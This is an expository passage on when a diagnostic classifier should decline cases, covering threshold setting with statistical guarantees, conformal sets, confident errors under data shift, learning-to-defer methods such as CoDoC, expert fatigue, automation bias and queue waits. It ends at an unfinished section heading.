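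In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested a distance score on small photographs of ten kinds of object. The score measured how far the network's internal representation of a photograph was from the average for the predicted class. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.822, compared with 0.923 for confidence. Combining distance with confidence and entropy gave 0.881, still worse than confidence alone. This is a good reason not to use this distance score for ambiguous cases. But all the photographs came from one collection and included little that was novel, so the test didn't measure how well the score would detect images from a broken camera or of an eleventh kind of object.

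A clinic that wants to catch both kinds of case should keep two scores, each with its own threshold, because a combined score wouldn't show which remedy a declined scan needs.

### Setting a threshold with a stated confidence

Suppose a clinic wants the selective error to stay below 2%, and it has 1,000 scans with confirmed diagnoses that were not used in training. If it tries many thresholds on these scans and takes the one that accepts the most scans with an error rate below 2%, that threshold may have passed by luck. Gogulapati describes a procedure that accounts for this, based on established statistical methods.

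First, the clinic fixes a list of, say, 20 candidate thresholds before it looks at the diagnoses. Second, it counts the accepted scans and the errors among them for each threshold. Third, it calculates an upper bound on each threshold's true error rate. For example, if a threshold accepts 800 scans with 8 errors, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 1.8%. If the true rate were 1.8%, a sample of 800 would contain 8 or fewer errors about 5% of the time.

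This bound would be enough if the clinic had only one candidate. With 20 candidates, each with a 5% chance of a bound that is too low, at least one bound could well be wrong. The clinic therefore allows each bound only a 0.25% chance of being too low, which keeps the chance of any mistake across the whole list at 5% or less. The bounds become wider:

| Scans accepted | Errors | Observed error | Bound if it is the only candidate | Bound if it is one of 20 |
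|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 700 | 3 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Finally, the clinic chooses the candidate threshold that accepts the most scans while keeping its bound within the target. Here, that threshold accepts 700 scans. If no candidate qualifies, the clinic cannot show that any of them meets the target, and it needs more confirmed cases or a looser target.

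Setting a threshold takes many confirmed cases. Even a threshold that makes no errors needs at least 149 accepted scans to support a 2% error target if it is the only candidate, and 297 if it is one of 20. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size with a 5% target, which by the same arithmetic requires at least 171 accepted images without an error. With only 250 images for setting the threshold, neither the distance score nor its combination with confidence and entropy could meet the target.

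With 1,000 images, entropy did much better. It accepted 84.8% of 10,000 new test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong, well below the 5% target. Some of that margin exists because the guarantee requires a stricter threshold. A looser one would have accepted more images and probably still met the target. The test used one network, trained once, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems.

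The guarantee, like the target, covers only the average over all accepted cases. It also assumes that the confirmed cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same population, an assumption that fails when a clinic buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the selective error even if the program's error rate on each group stays the same. In the four-group example, the program makes errors on 0.5% of group A and 3% of group B, and accepting both groups gives a selective error of 1.1%. If the clinic starts to see three scans from group B for every one from group A, the selective error rises to 2.4%.

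A classifier's scores can also shift at a new hospital. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi with the thresholds set at the first hospital. One classifier detected 42.4% of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at the first hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked X-rays with oedema above those without it fairly well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but almost all the X-rays with oedema scored below the old threshold. That threshold separated disease from no disease, but a rejection threshold uses the same scores and can fail in the same way. A hospital that installs a classifier should therefore reset its thresholds using its own confirmed cases.

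### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction, which can decline a case by returning both classes or neither, also sets its threshold on confirmed cases. For each of 99 such cases, the system computes how badly the classifier's output fits the true class, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to that class. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these values, say 0.7. For a new scan, the system keeps every class whose value is at most 0.7, which here means a probability of at least 0.3. It declines a scan with a 60% probability of cancer because it keeps both classes. For a scan at 85%, it keeps only cancer.

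The resulting set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. If the new scan comes from the same population as the 99, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has at most a 10% chance of landing in the last ten. This holds for any classifier, but only if the new scan is interchangeable with the old ones, so it fails under the same changes as the threshold guarantee.

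A clinic can easily misread the 90%, because it includes sets that contain both "cancer" and "clear". Such a set always contains the right answer but, as Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, has no practical value in a yes-or-no task. If 600 of 1,000 scans get both answers, all 100 permitted errors can fall among the other 400, which gives an error rate of 25% on the cases the program decides (the selective error). Lu and colleagues used a confidence threshold instead to predict which drug trials would succeed. A clinic that cares about the selective error should set a limit on it directly.

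Kalita and Singh adapted the conformal method to certify that an answer will survive small changes to an image. The method needs no diagnoses, because it only measures how far the changes move the logits. The certificate's failure rate stayed within the stated limit in all 84 runs. But a stable answer can still be wrong, and on a set of retinal scans, many of the wrong predictions were stable.

### Errors that passed in the brain-tumour study

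Alshamlan's classifier sorted 1,000 brain images into three tumour types and "no tumour". It was a version of LLaVA-Med, a model for medical images and text, trained further for the task. The rule on confidence and entropy withheld 18 images, including 12 of the 34 that the classifier got wrong. The other 22 errors went through as ordinary answers, each with a confidence of at least 0.6 and an entropy of no more than 1.0.

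The rule reduced selective error about two thirds as much as a perfect choice of 18 images would have. Because there were so few errors, the share it would catch on similar images is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 21% to 52%. Alshamlan had to work out the counts from three recorded percentages because the individual predictions had not survived. The images carried no patient identifiers, so nobody can check whether some patients appeared in both the training and test images. Such overlap would make the classifier look better than it is.

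Of the classifier's 34 errors, 33 confused one type of tumour with another. In the other, it called one of the 860 tumour images clear. It gave no false alarms on the 140 clear images. Of the 34 misclassified images, 23 showed a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. Most of the 22 errors that passed would do little harm in a system that only has to send tumour patients to a specialist, but they could do a great deal of harm in one that chooses treatment by tumour type.

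The classifier's average confidence was 96.4% and its accuracy 96.6%, so overconfidence, the usual explanation for errors like these, does not obviously explain them. The classifier could still be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. But even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes confident errors. If it gives 200 images a confidence of 95%, it should get about 10 of them wrong. Those 10 have the same score as the 190 correct ones, so a threshold must accept all 200 or decline all 200.

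A stricter threshold can reduce confident errors, but it also declines correct answers with the same scores. To decline those errors and keep the correct answers, the system needs information that the confidence score doesn't contain.

### Errors that passed in the endoscopy study

Confident errors were far more numerous in the endoscopy study. The researchers trained five models on 837 images of the digestive tract, all at the same resolution, and tested them on 5,909 images at other resolutions. The models had to separate abnormal findings, such as polyps and inflammation, from normal anatomy. For comparison, the researchers also trained and tested models on a random split of the same collection, so that the training and test images had the same mix of resolutions.

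On the random split, the AUROC for telling abnormal from normal images was 0.994. With the change in resolution, it fell to 0.723. Deferring the least confident images then helped only slowly:

| Images decided by the system | Images deferred | Accuracy on the decided images |
|---|---|---|
| 5,909 (100%) | 0 | 68.3% |
| 4,432 (75%) | 1,477 | 72.7% |
| 2,954 (50%) | 2,955 | 77.5% |
| 1,477 (25%) | 4,432 | 85.2% |

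On the random split, the most confident quarter of the images contained no errors. After the change in resolution, it contained about 219 errors. Given the reported sensitivity of 61.1% and specificity of 98.5%, about 200 of them must have been missed abnormalities. A clinic that used the system to clear patients would be relying on its "normal" results, which were the ones most often wrong.

The change had weakened the link between confidence and correctness. On the random split, entropy averaged 0.095 for correct answers and 0.509 for wrong ones. After the change, the averages were much closer, at 0.290 and 0.406. Entropy was still of some use, since it was highest for mild ulcerative colitis, an inflammation that even experts find hard to grade, and low for severe inflammation of the gullet, which is easy to see.

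Resolution was probably not the only cause. These models had only 837 training images, far fewer than the models on the random split, and images with different resolutions may also come from different devices or show different parts of the body. The researchers acknowledge this and call their experiment a stress test. The result is still a fair warning for a hospital that plans to install a classifier trained on a few hundred images from elsewhere.

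### Do other scores do better when the data change?

A classifier's own confidence is often a weak guide to its errors on changed data, but other measures rarely do much better. Chapagai and colleagues studied cases in which their two classifiers reported a disease. Between 47% and 66% of these reports were false alarms, depending on the hospital and the classifier. In five of six comparisons, the best single guide to the false alarms was the margin, the distance between the classifier's output and its decision threshold, but its AUROC in those five was only 0.646 to 0.685. In Hanoi, keeping the half of one classifier's reports with the largest margins cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, which is a real improvement but still leaves many errors.

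They also tested heatmaps, which show the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the answer. Many developers offer these as a safeguard, expecting readers to notice if the classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image. Adding a measure of how well the map matched the chest raised the AUROC by at most 0.011. In Hanoi, the measure made one classifier's error detector worse, because maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

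Kalita and Singh found that stability under small changes to the image predicted errors better than the margin did when they corrupted photographs with noise. Stability also helped detect adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to mislead a classifier. It separated altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence alone reached 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the genuine ones. But a detector that combined stability with confidence lost its advantage on kinds of corruption that were absent from its training data. This is a serious limitation because a hospital seldom knows in advance how its images will change. Kalita and Singh also cite a large benchmark of medical images by Steinmetz and colleagues (2026), in which no single score was best across all the changes tested.

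The most promising result is in Shin and Kim's *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026). They argue that confidence is inherently insensitive to some changes in an image, which alter the network's internal description of it but barely affect confidence. Most distance scores miss these changes too, since they largely measure how well separated the classes are, which confidence already reflects. Shin and Kim's score measures how typical the rest of the internal description is of the chosen class. Adding it to confidence matched or improved error detection in 382 of 385 tests on changed images, a count that includes ties. The largest gains were on natural changes, such as unusual photographs of familiar objects. Photographs of objects differ considerably from medical scans, so a hospital would need to see the same result on its own kind of image.

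Whichever score it uses, a hospital can't determine its current selective error from the scores. Somebody has to check a random sample of the classifier's confident answers. If a radiologist checks 149 such answers and finds no error, the hospital can again be 95% confident that the selective error is below 2%. Confident errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients, and a sample of that size could easily miss them.

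## When is it better to ask an expert?

Asking an expert is worthwhile when the expert is more likely than the classifier to be right about the case, by enough to justify the cost of asking. The classifier's low confidence isn't a sufficient reason to ask, because a scan that is hard for a program to classify may be hard for a radiologist too.

### Comparing the two on the same cases

In the example of 10,000 scans, the classifier declines 1,000 and makes 200 errors on the 9,000 it decides. It would have got 300 of the declined scans wrong, for an overall error rate of 5.0%. Sending those scans to a radiologist therefore reduces errors only if the radiologist gets fewer than 300 wrong. If the radiologist gets 150 of the 1,000 wrong, the whole system makes 350 errors, a rate of 3.5%. If the radiologist gets 320 wrong, the system makes 520 errors, or 5.2%, and the clinic has paid for 1,000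 readings that increased the number of errors.

A radiologist's overall accuracy doesn't show which result to expect. Suppose two radiologists, Dr Reyes and Dr Lind, have each read all 10,000 scans.

| | Errors on the 9,000 scans the classifier decides | Errors on the 1,000 it declines | Error rate working alone | Whole-system error with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 200 | 300 | 5.0% | – |
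| Dr Reyes | 650 | 150 | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Dr Lind | 80 | 320 | 4.0% | 5.2% |

A clinic that chose its expert by overall accuracy would choose Dr Lind, but Dr Reyes would be the better choice. She is less accurate than the classifier overall, but she improves the system because most of her mistakes are on scans that the classifier handles well. Dr Lind is more accurate than the classifier, but he does badly on the same scans as the classifier, so deferring to him gives a worse result than either of them working alone.

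To compare the classifier with the radiologist, a clinic needs a set of declined scans with the confirmed diagnosis and both answers recorded for each. Only the scans that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in error rates. Suppose that among 100 declined scans, only the radiologist is right on 18 and only the classifier is right on 3. The radiologist's error rate is then 15 points lower, with a 95% margin of about 8.5 points either way, so the clinic can be fairly sure that deferral helps. If the two error rates were 30% and 32%, a sample of 100 couldn't show which was better.

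### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", training a program to take the expert's strengths and weaknesses into account. One example is a program that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. An ordinary rejector would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its doubt. If the doctor knows some other illness well, the program should pass on more of those cases than its own doubt would justify.

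The objective is to minimise whole-system error. For every training case, the method needs the measurements x, the true class y and the expert's answer m. Let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if the classifier's answer h(x) goes out. The loss on one case is

(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y],

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The average of this loss over all cases is the whole-system error. Madras and colleagues show that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same on every case, so that a constant can take the place of the second bracket.

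In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive the rule that minimises this loss. As in Chow's rule, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the most likely class. Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − a, where a is the probability that the expert is right on cases with these measurements. The system should therefore defer when a is at least as high as p.

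This rule treats the expert's time as free. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) includes a cost c for each referral, so a classifier that is already fixed should defer if its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. This c covers only the cost of asking, whereas in Chow's rule it also had to cover the expert's errors.

The four groups of scans from the earlier example show how much this can change. Group D contains the 1,000 scans that the classifier declines. Dr Lind's 400 errors are spread as follows.

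| Group | Scans | Classifier wrong | Dr Lind wrong | Errors prevented per 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| B | 2,000 | 3% | 1% | 2 |
| C | 1,000 | 11% | 3% | 8 |
| D | 1,000 | 30% | 32% | −2 |

If Dr Lind has time for 1,000 scans, he should read group C and leave group D to the classifier. Whole-system error is then 4.2%, compared with 5.2% if he reads group D. Reading group B as well would lower it to 3.8%, but would take another 2,000 readings to prevent 40 errors. With a penalty of 0.05 per referral, only group C is worth referring. A rejector that uses only the classifier's confidence can't produce this policy, because it always refers group D first. It could refer both D and C, but that takes twice as many readings and leaves an error rate of 4.4%.

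Madras and colleagues tested the idea on court records, using a program to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They simulated a decision-maker who had extra information, but they reversed 30% of the decision-maker's answers for younger defendants. This decision-maker was less accurate overall than the program, but the best deferring system was more accurate than either. A larger share of its referrals came from the older group, where the decision-maker was reliable, than under ordinary rejection. A pair of cut-offs on the program's score could not have adapted in this way, because doing so requires the defendant's details as well as the score.

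### Training with a substitute loss

A program can't easily learn the optimal rule by minimising whole-system error directly. Training changes the program's internal numbers in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. A small step usually changes no decisions, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose a direction. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute and try to choose one that leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule.

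Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra class. A program that reads scans then has three outputs, "cancer", "clear" and "defer", which softmax turns into shares q. The loss on one case is

−ln q(true class) − [m = y] × ln q(defer).

The first term rewards the program for putting weight on the true class. The second applies only if the expert was right, and rewards the program for putting weight on "defer".

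Suppose 70% of scans of a certain kind show cancer, and the radiologist is right about 90% of them. The average loss on these scans is −0.7 ln q(cancer) − 0.3 ln q(clear) − 0.9 ln q(defer). It is smallest when the three outputs are in proportion to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, or 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" has the largest output, so the system defers. This is the right decision because the radiologist is right more often than the 70% the system would achieve by answering "cancer". Dividing the original probabilities by their total always preserves their order, so the largest one always gives the largest output. A substitute loss that leads to the optimal rule in this way is called "consistent". The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern, neither of which any clinic has.

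A simpler method separately trains one model to predict the class and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares their confidence. This method is also consistent. Mozannar and Sontag argue for training everything together because a limited model can then concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. In a simulation with two groups of cases, where the models were limited to linear boundaries and the expert was as good as possible on one group, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate. This advantage depended on a setting that made training ignore the true class wherever the expert was right, and it disappeared with the standard setting. On small photographs with a simulated expert, joint training gained about 1 point on average with the full training set. With only 2,000 training images, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 62.3% for separate training.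 The two methods did about equally well at detecting hate speech. Joint training therefore seems most useful when data are scarce or the model is simple.

### How CoDoC decides

A hospital that has bought an approved diagnostic program usually can't retrain it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a method for deciding when to defer to a clinician without changing the program. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023. For each scan, CoDoC uses only the program's score. To learn when to defer, it needs past cases with a score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis.

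The developers first choose a weight λ between 0 and 1. CoDoC then tries to make

λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

as large as possible for the whole system. Its advantage function gives, for each score, the amount by which this total would rise if cases with that score went to the clinician. CoDoC defers wherever the function is positive.

In a narrow band of scores just above its threshold, the program reports cancer, so deferring a scan changes the outcome only if the clinician calls it clear. Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 900 without, and the clinician cleared 1 of the ill women and 36 of the healthy ones in this band. Deferring would lose 1 point of sensitivity and gain 4 points of specificity. With λ = 0.5, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.015, so CoDoC defers. With λ = 0.9, which puts far more weight on finding cancers, it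 is 0.1 × 0.04 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.005, so CoDoC keeps the program's answer. Below the threshold, where the program reports no cancer, deferring changes the outcome only for scans that the clinician calls cancer.

With so few cancers, one woman can change the sign of the advantage in a narrow band of scores. An older approach tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that does best on the past cases, but many pairs may tie, and nothing shows which of them will do best on new cases. CoDoC instead spreads each past case over the neighbouring scores, which turns the advantage function into a smooth curve. The cut-offs are the points where the curve crosses zero. The developers choose the amount of smoothing using a separate set of cases. The two approaches gave nearly identical results with large sets of past cases, but smoothing did better on an American set with only 26 cancers to learn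 from.

### CoDoC's results on past readings

The largest test used mammograms (breast X-rays) of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle any disagreement.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
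| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Deferring to double reading gave the best result on both measures with a third of the usual readings. Dvijotham and colleagues put the fall in false alarms at 25%, though the specificities in the table imply about 20%. They also describe CoDoC with the first reader as more accurate than double reading, which is harder to accept because its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, meaning it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Their non-inferiority tests allowed a loss of up to five points, which is generous for cancer screening.

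CoDoC also helped a program that was much worse than the radiologists. In the American set with few cancers, specificity was 70.0% for the program alone, 84.5% for the radiologists and 90.9% for CoDoC, which needed a radiologist for fewer than half of the scans. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, but that figure is based on only about 30 cancers. At another American centre, the program from the English test was used on a population it had not been trained on. With new cut-offs learned from local cases, CoDoC could raise specificity 3.2 points above the radiologists' with about half the readings.

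The tuberculosis results are more mixed. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, keeping half to evaluate the method, to decide who should have a laboratory test. All five commercial programs did better than the radiologists, but CoDoC still raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, with almost no loss of sensitivity, by referring roughly a quarter to a third of cases to a radiologist. It did not clearly improve on the two strongest programs.

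To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two radiologists, the researchers allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral and chose the ranges using the test cases themselves. That should make any rule look better than it is, but the gain was still very small, so no rule based on those scores could have helped those radiologists much. A rule that also used the X-ray might have found cases where the radiologists were better, as the rejector in the court example picked out the older defendants. A clinic with enough past cases could run the same check before it pays for a deferral system.

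A score carries some information about the patient. Although CoDoC had no access to the women's ages, it deferred more of those over 70, whom the program handled worse than the readers did. But if two women have the same score, CoDoC must treat them alike, even if the radiologist is good at reading one woman's kind of scan and poor at reading the other's.

All these results come from past readings. When CoDoC deferred a mammogram, the researchers used the decision that clinicians had originally made while reading an ordinary mix of scans without a deferral system. This assumes that the clinicians would make the same decision if the scan came to them from a program that had declined it. Trials in working screening programmes, described in a later section, don't need this assumption.

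### Experts who also get the program's advice

A system can also choose how much help to give the expert. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, gave the rejector three choices: let the program decide, ask a radiologist, or ask a radiologist who also sees the program's output. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had checked for 14 findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, both with and without AI assistance. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers into one artificial expert.

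The program alone was right 92.0% of the time, the pooled radiologists 91.9%, and the pooled radiologists with guidance 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, which has no option of guidance, reached 92.0%, no better than the program alone. When the system could choose among all three, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and it sent 38% of the decisions to people.

The best rejector did just as well when its only input was which finding was in question. In effect, it had learned a list of which findings to leave to the program, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist with advice. A hospital could write down such a list and check it by hand. A surrogate loss from the learning-to-defer literature did worse, at 94.4% or less, which suggests that its consistency helps little with so few images.

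These numbers need confirmation. The pooled radiologist is not a real person whom a hospital could consult, and pooling hides the differences between individuals that deferral is supposed to exploit. The three-way choice again beat ordinary deferral on two larger collections, but there the researchers had to simulate the program's answers and those of the guided radiologists.

### Choosing among several experts

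If a hospital has eight radiologists, the optimal rule compares the probability of the most likely class with each radiologist's probability of being right, and lets whichever is highest decide the case. This rule is difficult to train. The obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives each expert an output and rewards every expert who was right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that a case that six of the eight experts got right then counts seven times as much in training as it would for an ordinary classifier. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so it hardly matters who decides them.

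Adding experts also narrows the gap between the outputs. Suppose the classifier's best answer has a 95% chance of being right and one expert has a 90% chance. The ideal outputs are 0.50 for the class and 0.47 for the expert. With eight such experts, they are 0.116 for the class and 0.110 for each expert. The order is still correct, but the gap is so narrow that a small training error can reverse the order.

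One proposed fix rewards only the program's preferred expert among those who were right. Training then lowers the program's outputs for all the other experts who were right. If a radiologist who is excellent on one rare disease starts with a slightly lower output than a colleague, the program may never learn to prefer her. Montreuil and colleagues avoid both problems by using one part of the model to estimate the class and another to estimate each expert's chance of being right. They report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs kept rare specialists and stayed stable as the number of experts grew. Their tests used synthetic data and standard research collections, so they don't show whether the method works with doctors.

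### Experts who get tired

A radiologist's accuracy may also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If their accuracy on doubtful scans matched these figures, a scan about which the program is 78% sure should go to the radiologist early in the morning and stay with the program a few hours later. The optimal rule is unchanged, except that the expert's probability of being correct depends on the time.

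Mou and colleagues trained systems to follow such changes. One version learns a separate deferral rule for each step in a session, and another also uses the expert's recent results. With a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week, the AUROC for detecting findings on chest X-rays rose from 0.79 to 0.84, averaged over 14 findings. The researchers had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller. They also replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers per person.

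Most of the benefit came from knowing the expert's usual pattern. In the simulations with photographs, withholding all recent results reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, as long as the expert followed that pattern. A clinic could therefore begin with one set of cut-offs for the early morning and another for later. Recent results matter more when an expert has an unusually bad day, but the system receives them only for cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no new results to show that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that a running record of each radiologist's mistakes could easily become a tool for monitoring staff.

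### What to tell the expert

When a deferred scan reaches Dr Reyes, it could come alone, with a note that the program declined it, or with both that note and the program's best guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested such messages on conservation data in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. People became significantly more accurate when they knew that the program had deferred a case but did not see its prediction.

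Hiding the program's prediction from the expert prevents automation bias, the tendency to accept a program's output even when one's own judgement was better. The program's answers are least reliable on the scans it declines. Dr Reyes gets 150 of the 1,000 declined scans wrong. Suppose that she is right and the program wrong on 180 scans, and that the program is right and she is wrong on 30. If she sees the program's answer and accepts it in half of these disagreements, she loses 90 correct answers and gains 15. Her errors rise to 225, and whole-system error rises from 3.5% to 4.25%. If she always accepts the program's answer, whole-system error returns to 5.0%, and the clinic pays for her review without any gain in accuracy.

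If she deferred to the program only when it was right, her errors would fall to 120. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that advice can help with some kinds of finding, so a hospital needn't ban it. The sensible default is to tell her that the program declined the scan, and to show her its answer only for findings on which the hospital has measured a benefit. Reading the scan before seeing the program's answer might also protect her judgement, though she could still change a correct answer to a wrong one.

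### A workload of hard cases

Dr Reyes made her 150 errors when she was reading all 10,000 scans, most of them easy. Under deferral, she gets only the hard ones. She may do better because she has more time for each scan and knows that it needs care, or worse because she has no easy scans in between and sees disease far more often. Mou and colleagues point out that tiredness may depend on how difficult the cases are, but they did not include this effect in their simulated experts. Dr Reyes's error rate on these scans could rise from 15% to 30% before deferral stopped being useful, whereas a radiologist who starts at 28% has almost no room to get worse.

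Loss of skill would take longer to appear. A radiologist who reads a tenth as many scans has less practice, and a trainee who sees only doubtful scans may never learn how much healthy people vary. None of the experiments above lasted long enough to measure this, and a replay of old readings can't detect it. The loss would matter most when the program was out of service and the radiologists had to read everything. A rejector trained on their old performance would also keep sending them scans that they could no longer read better than the program.

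A hospital can guard against some of this by giving its radiologists a random sample of the scans that the program decided with confidence. This keeps them in practice on ordinary cases, and the hospital needs the same sample to check the program's selective error. The hospital should also keep comparing the radiologists with the program on newly declined scans, using diagnoses confirmed later. Both take up reading time, so the hospital has to plan for them when deciding how many scans to defer.

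### When the queue is too long

A radiologist who can read 1,500 scans in a given period can't take 1,500 deferrals in that period without long delays. Scans arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so time lost in a quiet hour doesn't come back in a busy one. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reader, random arrivals and widely varying reading times, the mean wait before a reading starts is

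load / (1 − load),

measured in average reading times. The load is the share of the reader's time that the incoming scans would fill.

| Deferred scans | Load | Mean wait, in reading times | Mean wait if a reading takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 50% | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 1,200 | 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 1,350 | 90% | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 1,425 | 95% | 19 | 95 minutes |

Going from 1,200 deferrals to 1,425 adds 19% to the work but makes the average wait nearly five times as long. At 1,500, the queue would keep growing. The clinic in the earlier example set its coverage at 85% because its radiologists could read exactly 1,500 of the 10,000 scans. It would have done better to choose 88%. Waits would be half as long if every reading took the same time, and they would also be shorter if several radiologists shared one queue, but they would still rise steeply as the load approached 100%.

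Hard cases lengthen the queue further, because they probably take longer to read. If the average reading takes 5.5 minutes instead of 5, the load rises from 80% to 88% and the mean wait from 20 minutes to 40. A clinic that plans its staffing from the reading times of ordinary scans will therefore underestimate the queue.

When the queue gets too long, the clinic can raise c, the cost it assigns to each referral. This first removes the scans on which the expert adds least. In Dr Lind's case, the clinic would stop referring group B before group C. The classifier is also more confident about B, but for a different reason, which is that those scans are easy for everyone. How far to raise c depends on how a delay affects the patient. A screening service can let scans wait until the evening, but in an emergency department, a prompt answer from the program may be better than a more accurate one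 from a radiologist an hour and a half later.

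## When is it better to get more data or try another algorithm?

More data is worth getting if at least one possible result would change what happens to the patient and the benefit of that change exceeds the cost of the data. Running a second algorithm is worthwhile if it tends to be right on cases the first one gets wrong.

### What a test is worth

The earlier losses of 100 for a missed disease, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a referral put the referral zone between 0.02 and 0.80. The program would therefore refer a patient whose probability of disease is 0.30. Before sending her to a specialist, the clinic could run a blood test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

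Of 1,000 patients like her, 300 have the disease and 700 don't. The test is positive for 270 of the ill patients and 70 of the healthy ones, so the probability of disease after a positive result is 270/340, or 0.79. It is negative for 30 ill patients and 630 healthy ones, so the probability after a negative result is 30/660, or 0.045. Both figures are inside the referral zone, so she will see the specialist whatever the result, and the test has no value even if it is free.

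A better test has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95%. The probability of disease is 0.89 after a positive result and 0.009 after a negative one, so the program can report disease in the first case and clear the patient in the second. Per 1,000 patients, it misses 6 cases and raises 35 false alarms, for an average loss of 0.95 per patient, compared with 2 for a referral. The difference, 1.05, is the value of information. The test is worth buying if it costs less than that, which is about half the cost of a referral.

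The weaker test can still help other patients. At a starting probability of 0.05, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.006, which clears the patient, while a positive result raises it to 0.32, which still means a referral. The test is worth 1.22 here because a negative result changes the action. It is worthless only for patients with starting probabilities between about 0.16 and 0.31.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out this calculation for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived one probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* still teaches the method. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the method recommends too little testing because it treats sensitivity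 and specificity as fixed. Many tests return a number, and the best cut-off on that number depends on the patient's starting probability. Suppose a stricter cut-off gives the weaker blood test a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96%. A positive result then raises the patient's probability of disease from 0.30 to 0.90, and the test that seemed worthless has a value of 0.26.

### When the test and the classifier miss the same patients

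These calculations assume that the classifier and the test err independently given the disease. Among ill patients, the test must be as accurate for those the classifier rated doubtful as for those it rated clear, and the same must hold among healthy patients. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that the accuracy of a sequence of tests depends on whether their errors are independent as well as on the accuracy of each test. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, if two tests tend to agree more often than chance would produce, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. For example, a small tumour may be faint on a scan and also release little of the substance that a blood test measures.

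Suppose the better test's sensitivity is only 80% among patients whose probability of disease is 0.30. Those who test negative then have an 8% chance of disease, not 0.9%. If a clinic still clears them, it will miss 60 cases per 1,000 instead of 6, and its average loss will be 6.35, more than three times the loss from referring everyone. A clinic should measure the test's accuracy on patients the classifier has declined, because the manufacturer's figures come from a different mix of patients.

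### Testing until the answer is clear

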